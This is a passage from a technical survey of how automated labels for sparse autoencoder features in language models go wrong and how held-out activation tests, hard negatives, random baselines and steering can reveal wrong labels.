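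Labelling pipelines can reduce the bias by also sampling weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues show their labelling model 40 passages from different levels of activation strength, and Kim and colleagues use five from each of four levels. In the invented case, suppose the 3,000 contract tokens activate the feature most strongly. Five passages from each quarter of the ranking would then include about six contracts and fourteen other texts, and a good labelling model would not label the feature "contracts". But Paulo and colleagues' passages are only 32 tokens long, and they expect their pipeline to do poorly on features that depend on longer contexts.

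The bias is most extreme for a feature that is active almost everywhere. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined 32 public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, one per layer, each with 32,768 features. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels. One feature had a label about discussions of climate change but was active on almost 97% of tokens. If one token in a thousand concerned climate change, the feature's precision could be at most about 0.1%. The label may still describe the passages where the feature is strongest, but on most tokens the feature's activity is not evidence that the text concerns climate change.

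Ronge and colleagues also found features that activated far more strongly on the marker that opens every text than on any ordinary word. One was labeled "monetary values and financial information", which describes only its weaker activations.

### Passages that fit two descriptions

Even a representative sample can lead to a wrong label if all the passages have two things in common. Ronge and colleagues found a feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" that was active on the token "coff", whether the word was "coffee" or "coffin". When they subtracted the feature, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, with a label about Morocco, was active on words such as "morsel" and "morals".

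Ordinary text mentions coffee much more often than coffins. If 95% of the "coff" words in a corpus were about coffee, a random sample of twenty passages activating a "coff" feature would contain only coffee words about 36% of the time. A coffee feature would produce such a sample every time, so the sample would favour the wrong label, "coffee", by nearly 3 to 1. A labelling model that also assigned topics a higher prior probability than letter sequences would give the wrong label a fairly high probability. To tell the two labels apart, a researcher needs text that fits only one of them, such as a sentence about a coffin.

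A label can also name a topic when the feature responds to the surrounding phrase. Ronge and colleagues tested a feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It was mainly active on words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself. The strongest examples in ordinary text would be about drinks because those phrases usually come before the name of a drink.

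Another feature, labelled as referring to "exposure to hazards or influential experiences", was also active on text about a photographer adjusting the exposure of a picture. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the labelling model missed the simpler description, the word "exposure", or the feature combines several concepts that happen to share that word.

They picked their examples by hand and tested them on short texts, so their study shows that a public set of labels contains such errors but not how common they are. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests one kind of label more systematically. The researchers took the top 100 candidate "reasoning" features in each of several combinations of model, layer and dataset, then inserted the tokens that most activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning.

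Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, with average increases of about 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations. A few typical words were therefore enough to produce much of the activity that had made these features look like signs of reasoning. The percentages include features that responded only weakly, and an increase doesn't show that context has no effect. But a researcher who sees such a feature active can't safely conclude that the model is reasoning, because words that often appear in reasoning might be enough to activate it.

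### Labels that fit several features

A label can be true of its feature and still be too broad to identify it. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) measured how often features share a label, using 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. There were only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns".

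McCann expresses the ambiguity in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer that halves the number of possibilities. Picking out one of 722 equally likely features takes $\log_2 722 = 9.50$ bits. If $n_a$ features share the label $a$, someone who knows the label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits to find the right one. The average over all $N$ features is

$$H(F \mid A) = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a = 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

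The labels therefore supply $9.50 - 2.85 = 6.65$ bits, or 70% of the information needed to identify a feature. The remaining 2.85 bits equal the uncertainty of choosing among $2^{2.85} \approx 7$ equally likely features. The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for $\frac{101}{722}\log_2 101 \approx 0.93$ bits, about a third of the remaining uncertainty.

Two features labelled "plural nouns" could respond to different things. If one researcher shows that a "plural nouns" feature helps a model choose between "is" and "are", another who sees a feature with that label active on a different text could wrongly conclude that the same mechanism is at work. The people who labelled the features sometimes recorded such differences in separate notes, for example that one feature was active in algebra and another in scientific writing. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had hedges such as "mostly" or "except".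 A tool that displays only the label omits these details.

The 70% figure doesn't carry over directly to other SAEs. Thirteen of the fifteen most common labels are about singular and plural forms, so the collection concentrates on a narrow area of grammar where we would expect many collisions. The 101 "plural nouns" features are also spread over 18 locations in the two models, so anyone who knows a feature's location has about six candidates left on average. But McCann counts "promotes plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" as different labels, which understates the ambiguity. The counts for the two models also add up to 747, but McCann mentions removing only one duplicate to reach 722.

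McCann expects automated labels to collide at least as often, but did not test this. Exact repeats may be less frequent because automated labels are often longer than McCann's, which averaged three words. Other evidence suggests that automated labels tend to be too broad. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) identifies this problem and tests automated explanations against sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, warns that labels can be too general or too specific depending on the labelling prompt.

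Conversely, more specific labels can make two features seem different when they hardly are. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in layer 18, with labels that distinguished, for example, café culture from coffee's cultural significance. They wrote ten terms to suit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded, after adjusting for differences in scale. If the labels marked real distinctions, the matching feature should have responded more strongly than the other four to each set of terms. It did so for only two of the five sets, compared with one expected by chance.

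The test was small, and it put the drinks feature at a disadvantage because that feature responds only after a phrase like "cup of". Even so, a researcher who picked one of these features based on its label would have had little reason to expect the distinction to hold.

### Exceptions that no example shows

Someone who read enough passages where the "coff" feature is active would eventually notice that it is active on coffins. But passages where a feature is active can't show where it should be active and isn't. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) shows that SAEs produce such gaps systematically.

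One feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B appeared to detect tokens that start with the letter S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe could recover its first letter from the activation. Instead, a feature that responds to "short" in its various spellings was active.

The researchers compared both features' directions with the probe's direction for "starts with S" to see how the "short" feature also represented the letter S. The "short" feature's similarity to the probe's direction was 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's. But on the word "short", it activated about five times as strongly as the main feature typically did, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature. This effect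 was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction.

The model had therefore used the first-letter information, but through a feature that a reader would expect to represent only the word "short". The other feature, labeled "starts with S", was inactive. Someone who trusted that label would have wrongly concluded that the model was not representing the first letter, because the label does not mention this exception.

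Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty explains it. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for the word "short". Suppose both have length 1 and are perpendicular, and that the activation for "short" is $s + t$. With separate features for $s$ and $t$, each has strength 1, and the penalty is $2\lambda$. The SAE could instead learn one feature with the direction

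$$d = \frac{s+t}{\sqrt{2}}$$

which also has length 1. At strength $\sqrt{2}$ it reproduces the activation exactly, and the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$. The "starts with S" feature must then be inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would contain $s$ twice. Nothing is lost in accuracy, because the word "short" always starts with S.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial dataset with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only alongside a more general one, the SAE represented the specific feature with the combined direction of both, and its version of the general feature was inactive whenever the specific one was present.

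The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes over. The language-model experiments all concern first letters, where the right answer is easy to check. The researchers worry that features for bias or deception may have the same gaps, which would matter much more, but they did not test any.

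Sparsity also affects the type of error. In the same study, first-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in very sparse SAEs, and low precision and high recall in less sparse ones. A feature labeled "starts with S" could therefore miss many cases in a very sparse SAE and produce many false alarms in a less sparse one.

A larger SAE can also split one feature into several. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". This is harmless if the labels mention the difference, but if both labels are "starts with L", each omits a large exception. Kim and colleagues describe a stranger split. One feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. The label for the "state" feature was accurate, and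 an expert noticed the exception only by comparing the two features' passages.

The three experts in Kim and colleagues' study classified only 18 to 57 of 16,384 features as arbitrary splits of this kind. That doesn't show that absorption is rare, because by default their system compares only features whose directions have a similarity of at least 0.40. The "short" feature's similarity to the "starts with S" probe was 0.12, so a similar pair of features could easily fall below the cutoff.

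### What the labelling model would write anyway

If the passages have no clear pattern, the labelling model can still write a plausible description, much as an activation oracle can answer a question about an uninformative activation. The label then depends more on the model's training prior than on the passages. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes training a labelling model to avoid this. The model writes several candidate explanations, and the researchers check whether text based on each one activates the feature. They keep plausible explanations that fail this test as examples of what not to write.

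A researcher could measure the effect with a simple control, by giving the labelling model twenty unrelated passages with random words marked and counting how often it produces a specific label. If it did so often, a specific label would be weak evidence that a feature has a specific meaning. None of the labelling studies described here reports running this control, so the labelling model's prior plausibly plays a role, but its effect is largely unmeasured.

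Kim and colleagues suggest that different labelling models have different priors, which would help explain why their explanations often contradict each other. Their system, DECODE, collects explanations from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and treats agreement as a sign of reliability. But these models can also agree because they learned from similar text, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may reflect shared biases.

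Labels can also influence the people who check them. One expert could not find a concept in a feature's passages and borrowed one from the explanations, "careful examination of records", but rejected it after rereading the passages and finding several mismatches. Another expert usually read the explanations first and later changed three verdicts from inadequate to well explained. Kim and colleagues attribute those changes to anchoring, the excessive influence of the first description the expert read.

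Features can also be labelled from their directions instead of from passages. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, argue that labels based on outside observation are superficial. They insert a feature's direction into a language model and fine-tune the later layers to describe it. This should avoid the bias that comes from relying on the strongest passages, but it makes the labelling model a decoder with its own training prior. *SAEExplainer* notes that methods of this general type learn from feature directions paired with existing explanations, so they could learn the errors in those explanations too.

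### How many labels are wrong?

DECODE comes closest to an overall estimate. Kim and colleagues asked three experts to assess all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, and each expert took about two hours. For each feature, the system showed passages where it was active and the three explanations. The experts classified a small number of features themselves, and a classifier trained on their decisions classified the rest.

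| Final classification | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| No coherent pattern in the feature | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Explanations missed a word pattern | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Explanations missed a topic or context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Arbitrary split between two features | 57 | 18 | 42 |

On these figures, 45–51% of the features have adequate explanations, and most of the others have no recognisable pattern. If that is right, better labelling prompts would fix only a small part of the problem, because no short label would be true of those features.

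The exact shares in the table can't be trusted much, because over 99% of the decisions behind them came from a classifier that scored poorly when checked. The experts made final decisions on only 88, 85 and 106 features. To check the results, one of the researchers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, separately classified the 233 features that at least one expert had decided. Compared with this reference, the experts' decisions had an average F1 score of 0.60–0.65 across the five categories, while the classifier's scored only 0.23–0.29. The classifier may do better on ordinary features, since the reference set contains many difficult ones.

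Among the features that the experts decided themselves, they judged 47%, 47% and 58% well explained. These samples aren't random either, because the system deliberately selected some ambiguous cases. Missed patterns were uncommon here too, at about 6–11%. But the experts spent only about a minute on each feature, and one remarked that word patterns were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. So some of the features with "no coherent pattern" may have one that nobody noticed.

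SAE developers can reasonably reply that they never presented automated labels as facts. Ronge and colleagues cite work from Anthropic that treats the labels as hypotheses, and an earlier admission that a feature may have additional meanings when it activates weakly. In a 2024 comparison, EleutherAI also found that language models' explanations were similar to those written by people.

Many features match simple concepts. One coffee feature in layer 18 responded to coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and its activity rose steadily across four groups of sentences of increasing relevance to coffee. Ronge and colleagues also found features for regret, lists and phrases like "would have" that behaved as their labels suggested.

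This evidence supports using labels to decide which features to examine, especially for concrete subjects, but not relying on any individual label. A label's similarity to human explanations is weak evidence that it is correct, because people and language models may work from the same unrepresentative passages. McCann's collisions all come from labels that people wrote. Ronge and colleagues found three features labeled exactly "references to coffee", in layers 6, 19 and 29, and each activated differently on the same text about coffee. A researcher would have to test each one to learn which words it responds to.

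## Which tests on text reveal a wrong feature label?

A feature label can be read as a prediction that the feature will be active on text that fits the description and inactive on other text. Held-out activation tests check this prediction, but whether they expose a wrong label, such as "antibiotic prescriptions" for feature 4,112, depends mostly on which passages the researcher includes.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

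In simulation, a language model reads the label and a passage, then predicts the feature's strength on every token. The researcher runs the same passage through the target model and the SAE, and computes the correlation between the predicted strengths $p_i$ and the real ones $a_i$ over $n$ tokens:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i-\bar{a})(p_i-\bar{p})}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_p}$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{p}$ are averages and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_p$ are standard deviations. On the passage about a thirty-day free trial, a model that knew only the label would predict zero throughout, while the real feature was active on "thirty-day". The correlation would fall, which would count against the label. Simulation can also catch a label that gets the feature's location right but its strength wrong. It is expensive, however. In 2024, EleutherAI estimated a cost of $4,700 per million features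 with a cheap language model, compared with $125 for detection or fuzzing.

In a detection test, a judge model reads the label and predicts only whether each passage activates the feature anywhere. In EleutherAI's version, the researcher sorts the active passages by strength into ten equal groups, takes five from each, adds 20 random inactive passages, and shows the judge five passages at a time. This catches labels that describe only the strongest passages. Given the label "antibiotic prescriptions", the judge would reject the pottery class and the two-year lease, although both activate the feature. But it would accept a prescription that mentions both a drug and a number of days, and the test would not show that it had relied on the drug instead of the number of days.

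Fuzzing is meant to catch that error. In some passages it marks the tokens where the feature is active, and in others it marks randomly chosen inactive tokens. The judge has to decide which passages are marked correctly. If the marks were on "amoxicillin" instead of "ten-day", a judge that trusted the label would probably accept them, and the label would lose points.

EleutherAI's judge mostly failed to recognise incorrectly marked passages, even though the wrongly marked tokens were chosen at random. Five in seven of the passages were marked correctly, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on correctly and incorrectly marked passages, which would be 50% for such a judge.

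EleutherAI also gave the judge random labels for comparison. This control serves the same purpose as swapping the activation when testing a decoder. If "antibiotic prescriptions" scores no better than a label taken from another feature, the judge's correct answers didn't depend on the label's meaning.

A label can fail on passages that activate the feature only slightly less than those used to write it. The forum post *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* describes labelling 40 features of Gemma-3-27B from the five passages that activated each most strongly, then testing the labels on the next ten. Detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance. One label was about the print-on-demand website Redbubble. The top three passages discussed it, but the seventh was a release note for a bug fix and the eighth was an article about an Indian forest bandit. Labels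 that a language model wrote from NLA explanations of the activations did no better. The sample is very small, and similar scores for every labelling method could also mean that the scoring was faulty, as the post acknowledges.

### What 90% means for a rare feature

Suppose a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, and its label gives the right answer for 90% of active tokens and 90% of inactive ones. A million tokens include 1,000 active ones, of which the label picks out 900. They also include 999,000 inactive ones, and the label wrongly picks out 10% of those, or 99,900. The share of the chosen tokens that are truly active is

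$$\frac{900}{900+99{,}900} \approx 0.9\%$$

This share is the label's precision. The label is now the detector of the feature's activity, unlike in the contracts example.

The problem is less extreme for whole passages. If the active tokens were scattered at random, about 3% of 32-token passages would contain at least one, and a label with the same 90% accuracies would still have a precision of only about 23%.

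A test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples hides this. With 50 of each, the label would pick out 45 active examples and five inactive ones, for a precision of 90%. Precision is this high only because active examples are far more common in the test than in ordinary text.

To estimate a label's precision in ordinary text, a researcher has to measure how often it wrongly picks out inactive tokens. For at least half of the chosen tokens to be active, this error rate can be at most about 0.09%. Twenty random inactive examples are too few to establish that, since a label with a 1% error rate would produce no errors on them 82% of the time. Ruling out an error rate above 0.09% with 95% confidence would take about 3,300 independent inactive tokens with no errors.

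Whether a test reveals a wrong label also depends on the metric used to score it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 metrics by damaging correct labels in two ways. One test makes a label too narrow by removing half of the places where it applies, and the other makes it too broad by adding places where it should not apply. A reliable metric should give a clearly lower score in both cases. Only five metrics did, and accuracy was not one of them.

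Another failure was AUROC, a common way to report detection and fuzzing scores. It is the probability that the judge ranks a random active example above a random inactive one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To see why it fails, suppose a label picks out exactly the 1,000 active tokens in the million, and then someone broadens it to include 1,000 inactive tokens as well:

| Metric | Correct label | Label that is twice too broad |
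|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 99.9% |
| AUROC | 1.000 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The feature is inactive on half of the tokens that the broader label covers, but accuracy and AUROC barely change because there are so many inactive tokens overall. F1 and intersection over union (the number of tokens where the label applies and the feature is active, divided by the number where at least one of these is true) ignore the inactive tokens that the label correctly leaves out. Both were among the five metrics that passed.

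Correlation also passed, but it failed when Oikarinen and colleagues computed it only on the strongest examples plus some random ones, as researchers often do to save money. A slightly wrong label is probably wrong mostly on examples in neither group. Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as a minimum requirement, so a metric that passes both could still have other faults.

### Inactive passages that nearly fit

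EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" is too broad, but a test with random inactive passages is unlikely to show it, because most of them don't contain the word and the judge correctly rejects them. Exposing the error requires a hard negative, which is a passage that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, such as one about a bus stop. A label that mentions only "don't" is too narrow, and exposing that error requires an active passage with "won't".

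Researchers can find hard negatives by looking for passages that activate a different feature with a similar direction. Ma and colleagues search for inactive sentences that resemble the activating ones, and use them to try to disprove labels. They also replace the usual single description with a structured label with several components, which makes it easier to describe a feature with more than one meaning, and then refine the explanation over repeated rounds organised as a tree. They report that both changes improved the explanations, and that testing against similar sentences exposed biases in existing labelling methods. Anyone who revises a label using hard negatives needs new ones for the final score, because the revised label may fit only the examples that prompted the revision.

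Recent results show how much the choice of negatives matters. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, had one language model write labels from up to ten top-activating examples and five from each of four activation levels. A second model then tested the labels on different articles, using up to 50 active passages per feature and 50 random inactive ones. For the hard negatives, they used up to 50 inactive passages that activated a feature with a similar direction. The table shows average AUROC for five of their eight target models, with a Qwen model writing the labels and a Mistral model testing them:

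| Target model | Random features, random negatives | Random features, hard negatives | Most important features, random negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.470 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.551 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.521 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.835 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.761 |

Labels for randomly chosen features scored 0.70–0.83 with random negatives and 0.64–0.71 with hard ones, across all eight models and both labelling models. On average, hard negatives removed about a third of the labels' advantage over chance. They also removed most of the differences between models. Gemma-2-9B's labels scored clearly higher than GPT-2's with random negatives, but almost the same with hard ones.

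A label can fail on a hard negative even though no better short description of the feature may exist. For example, if a researcher tests the label "starts with S" on the word "short", the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found could leave the general feature inactive, which would lower the label's score. The lower score would still be a good reason not to use the feature as a detector of the letter S.

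The last column of the table covers the 100 features whose removal most increased the target model's prediction error. Researchers often select features this way, and in several models the labels of these features were close to useless. This happened because some activations contain a few enormous values, which make nearly all of the variation lie along one direction. The SAE can build that direction from many sets of features, and Delisle and Tan found that it used a different set in each training run. These arbitrary features dominated the importance ranking.

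When they removed the direction before training the SAE, the score for the most important features rose from 0.470 to 0.727 on GPT-2 and from 0.521 to 0.722 on Qwen-2.5-7B, but fell from 0.835 to 0.742 on Llama-3.1-8B. The low scores also depended partly on which model wrote the labels. When Mistral wrote them, GPT-2's most important features scored 0.665 before the removal, rather than 0.470. All these tests used Wikipedia text, so the scores could differ on conversations or code.

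### Writing new text for the feature

A corpus may not contain enough passages to show where a feature should be active but isn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) therefore generate new passages in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collect 15 short activating passages: the ten that activate it most strongly and five sampled with a preference for stronger activations. GPT-4.1-mini then writes ten similar passages. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it.

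The generating model does not receive a label. In early experiments, including an automated label in the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this is because such labels are sometimes too general and imprecise.

They applied the method to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features. Of the 2,061 features tested, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, but 82 of those had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. A researcher relying on the interpretability score would have trusted these 82 features, although they failed to activate on at least half of the new text written to resemble their own examples.

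With only ten passages per feature, some of these low scores will be due to chance. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.8 and the passages were independent, we would expect about 44 features to score 0.5 or less and almost none to score 0.2 or less. At least the 23 worst scores are therefore probably not due to chance.

The low scores could also have come from poor writing by the generating model. Human annotators compared passages with a feature's activating examples without knowing each passage's source. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. The sample was small, with 62 generated passages and 24 real ones, but the result makes poor writing an unlikely explanation for most of the failures.

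Features were less sensitive in larger SAEs, with average sensitivity of 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. These averages include only features that activated on at least 15 passages in two million tokens and stayed active when the passages were shortened. In the million-feature SAEs, 79% of features failed these requirements. The averages therefore underrepresent rare features and those that depend on long contexts, which are arguably the most interesting to an auditor.

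Sensitivity is a property of the feature, so it can't show by itself whether a label is wrong. In a related test, EleutherAI's generation scoring, a language model writes passages from the label. EleutherAI found that for many labels, these passages didn't activate the feature. Comparing the two tests helps show whether the label or the feature is at fault. If passages written from the examples activate the feature but passages written from the label don't, the label has probably left out something important. If neither set activates it, the feature itself may be unreliable, and a better label wouldn't help much.

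A language model can also write passages specifically to refute a label. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* for features that seemed to indicate reasoning. They looked for non-reasoning text that activates a feature and reasoning text that doesn't, and judged none of the features to be genuine reasoning features.

### Scoring a feature without a label

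A low detection score may mean that the labelling model wrote a bad description, or that the feature has no pattern to describe. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) separates these possibilities by testing features without labels. In its main test, intruder detection, a person or language model sees five passages and tries to identify the intruder. Four of the passages activate the feature at a similar strength. The intruder activates other features but not this one, and random tokens in it are marked to match the others. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

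Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves, and they may be better at it than most people. On 105 features from SAEs for a small model, SmolLM2 135M, they found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the other four passages were among those that activated the feature most strongly. About a third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores and were usually somewhat lower.

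Paulo and Belrose also propose a version that needs less compute. It uses an embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector so that similar passages have similar vectors. The score depends on whether a new activating passage is closer to other activating passages than to inactive ones. Existing embedding models did poorly, possibly because they couldn't process the marks on active tokens, so Paulo and Belrose had to fine-tune one.

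Their tests help explain why labels written from the strongest passages fail on weaker ones. In one variation, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength level. When four came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time, compared with about 20% expected if strength made no difference to meaning. Accuracy was no better than chance when most passages were weak, perhaps because weak passages have less in common.

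A high intruder score shows that a feature has a recognisable pattern, but its label may still be wrong. The "coff" feature would probably score very high, because four passages with "coffee" or "coffin" are easy to tell apart from one with neither, but the label "references to coffee" would still be wrong. When a feature has a high intruder score and a low detection score, it makes sense to rewrite the label. When both are low, a researcher should probably not rely on any short label for that feature.

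### Labels for an untrained network

Even a good score on held-out text may not reflect anything the target model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with randomized weights. Some copies kept the trained model's token embeddings, some did not, and others used the model's weights from before training. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested labels for 100 features from each SAE.

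In the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained network and its random copies overlapped across the layers tested. Only a control that replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise at each occurrence scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in smaller models, and other researchers had earlier found a clear gap in single-layer models.

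This control suggests why labels can predict accurately even for a random network. The network starts with the same vector every time the word "stop" appears, and some of that consistency survives its random layers. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "stop", and a label such as "the word *stop*" will accurately predict where that feature is active. Random noise removes the consistency, so the SAE has no such feature to find.

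These results show that a high average score is not evidence that an SAE has found concepts the model learned, but they don't show that any particular label is false. The label "the word *stop*" could be completely accurate in both networks, since the test only measures whether a label predicts activity. An average fuzzing score also doesn't capture how the trained network's features differ in complexity from the random network's. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as we would expect if some of them represented more abstract ideas.

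*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar comparison but randomises the SAE instead of the language model. SAEs with random components scored 0.87 on average for interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. Differences this small are hard to interpret. Chanin audited a standard set of SAE metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, partly by repeating them on the same SAE with different random seeds, and found more noise than researchers generally assume.

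### A minimum test for one label

Before relying on the label "antibiotic prescriptions", a researcher should begin by testing it on passages that activate the feature at every strength level, leaving out any that the labelling model received. Ten passages from each tenth of the activation range would be a reasonable start. The researcher should keep the scores for each level separate, because an average could hide that the label works well for the strongest activations and fails for the rest.

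The inactive passages should include hard negatives, such as "The lab tested the strain for resistance to amoxicillin", which mentions an antibiotic but no length of time. The researcher can also add passages that activate features with similar directions. Because hard negatives are deliberately unrepresentative, the researcher needs a separate, much larger random sample to estimate the label's precision in ordinary text.

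Comparing passages written from the label with passages written from the activating examples can reveal what the label leaves out. Given only the label "antibiotic prescriptions", a language model might write "Take one amoxicillin tablet with food", which mentions no fixed period and would not activate the feature. Given the examples, it would usually copy the "ten-day course" along with the drug, and the passage would activate the feature. But if all the examples were prescriptions, neither set would include anything like the pottery class, so generated text can't replace passages from the weaker activation levels.

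The random-network baseline requires training an SAE on a randomised copy of the target model, then labelling and testing its features in the same way. This takes a lot of compute, but one baseline works for every label for that SAE. If the label scores no higher than typical labels from the random network, its score is not evidence of a learned concept. EleutherAI describes a partial check that takes less compute, which places an activating token among 19 random tokens. If the feature is still active on "day" in such a sequence, it may be responding to the word alone, and the label "fixed lengths of time" would be too broad as well. The researcher has to test any replacement label on new passages, having already used the old ones to choose it.

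## Can a label fit the text and still misstate what the feature does in the model?

A label can pass every held-out activation test and still be wrong about what its feature does, because those tests only measure when the feature is active. Someone who sees a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" activate may conclude that it makes the model deny having feelings. That claim is about the feature's effect on the output, so it needs a different kind of evidence.

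### What activates a feature and what it changes

A label written from top-activating examples describes what a feature's row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ picks out. Steering uses only the feature's direction, which comes from $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. To steer with the feature, a researcher scales this direction to length 1, calls it $d$, and adds it to the activation $x$ at a chosen strength $c$:

$$x' = x + c\,d$$

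The target model then continues from $x'$. A negative $c$ subtracts the direction. The encoder row does not appear in this equation, and the effect depends on the model's later layers, which play no part in training a standard SAE. If $\ell_t$ is the score the model gives to token $t$ as the next token, then for small $c$

$$\Delta \ell_t \approx c\; g_t \cdot d$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to $x$ raises $\ell_t$ fastest. If $d$ is perpendicular to $g_t$ for every token, gentle steering does almost nothing to the next token, however well the label predicts the feature's activity. If $d$ lines up with the gradient of some unexpected token, the feature has an effect that the label doesn't mention.

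Suppose a researcher has corrected the label of feature 4,112 to "fixed lengths of time", and the new label passes every test on text. Steering with the feature might make the model mention deadlines, or it might change nothing. It might also make the model write like a lawyer, since contracts often specify lengths of time. The researcher can't tell which will happen from the passages that activate the feature.

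Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a feature in layer 8 that was active on the word "primary". When they steered with it strongly, the model repeatedly wrote "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". This makes sense for a model that predicts the next word, but a reader of the label would have expected the model to write "primary".

Descriptions of what activates a feature and what it promotes can also complement each other. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

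### An earlier result on neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues described this problem before SAE labels were common. They distinguished information a model encodes from information it uses, and tested 300 explanations that GPT-4 had written for single neurons in GPT-2 XL. They chose explanations that had scored at least 0.8 in an automated test. Only 64% of the text that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and 50% of the text that activated the neuron fitted the explanation.

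In a causal test, researchers gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced some neurons' values with their values from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons supply the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, replacing the values of neurons picked out by GPT-4's explanations changed the answer about as often as replacing those of random neurons.

Huang and colleagues found much stronger effects when they picked neurons by measuring how closely each one's activity tracked the relevant words. Some of the failure therefore probably came from explanations that were already wrong about activation, so this isn't a clean case of labels that fit the text but misstate the effect. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer.

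### Labels written from the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to label a feature by its effect. The first, VocabProj, applies the model's final step directly to the feature's direction:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d)$$

Here LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts a vector into a score for every token. The highest entries in $w$ correspond to the tokens the direction would promote if the layers in between left it unchanged. The second method, TokenChange, avoids that assumption by amplifying the feature while the model processes 32 short random texts and recording which tokens' scores change most. Both methods then use a language model to turn the list of tokens into a label.

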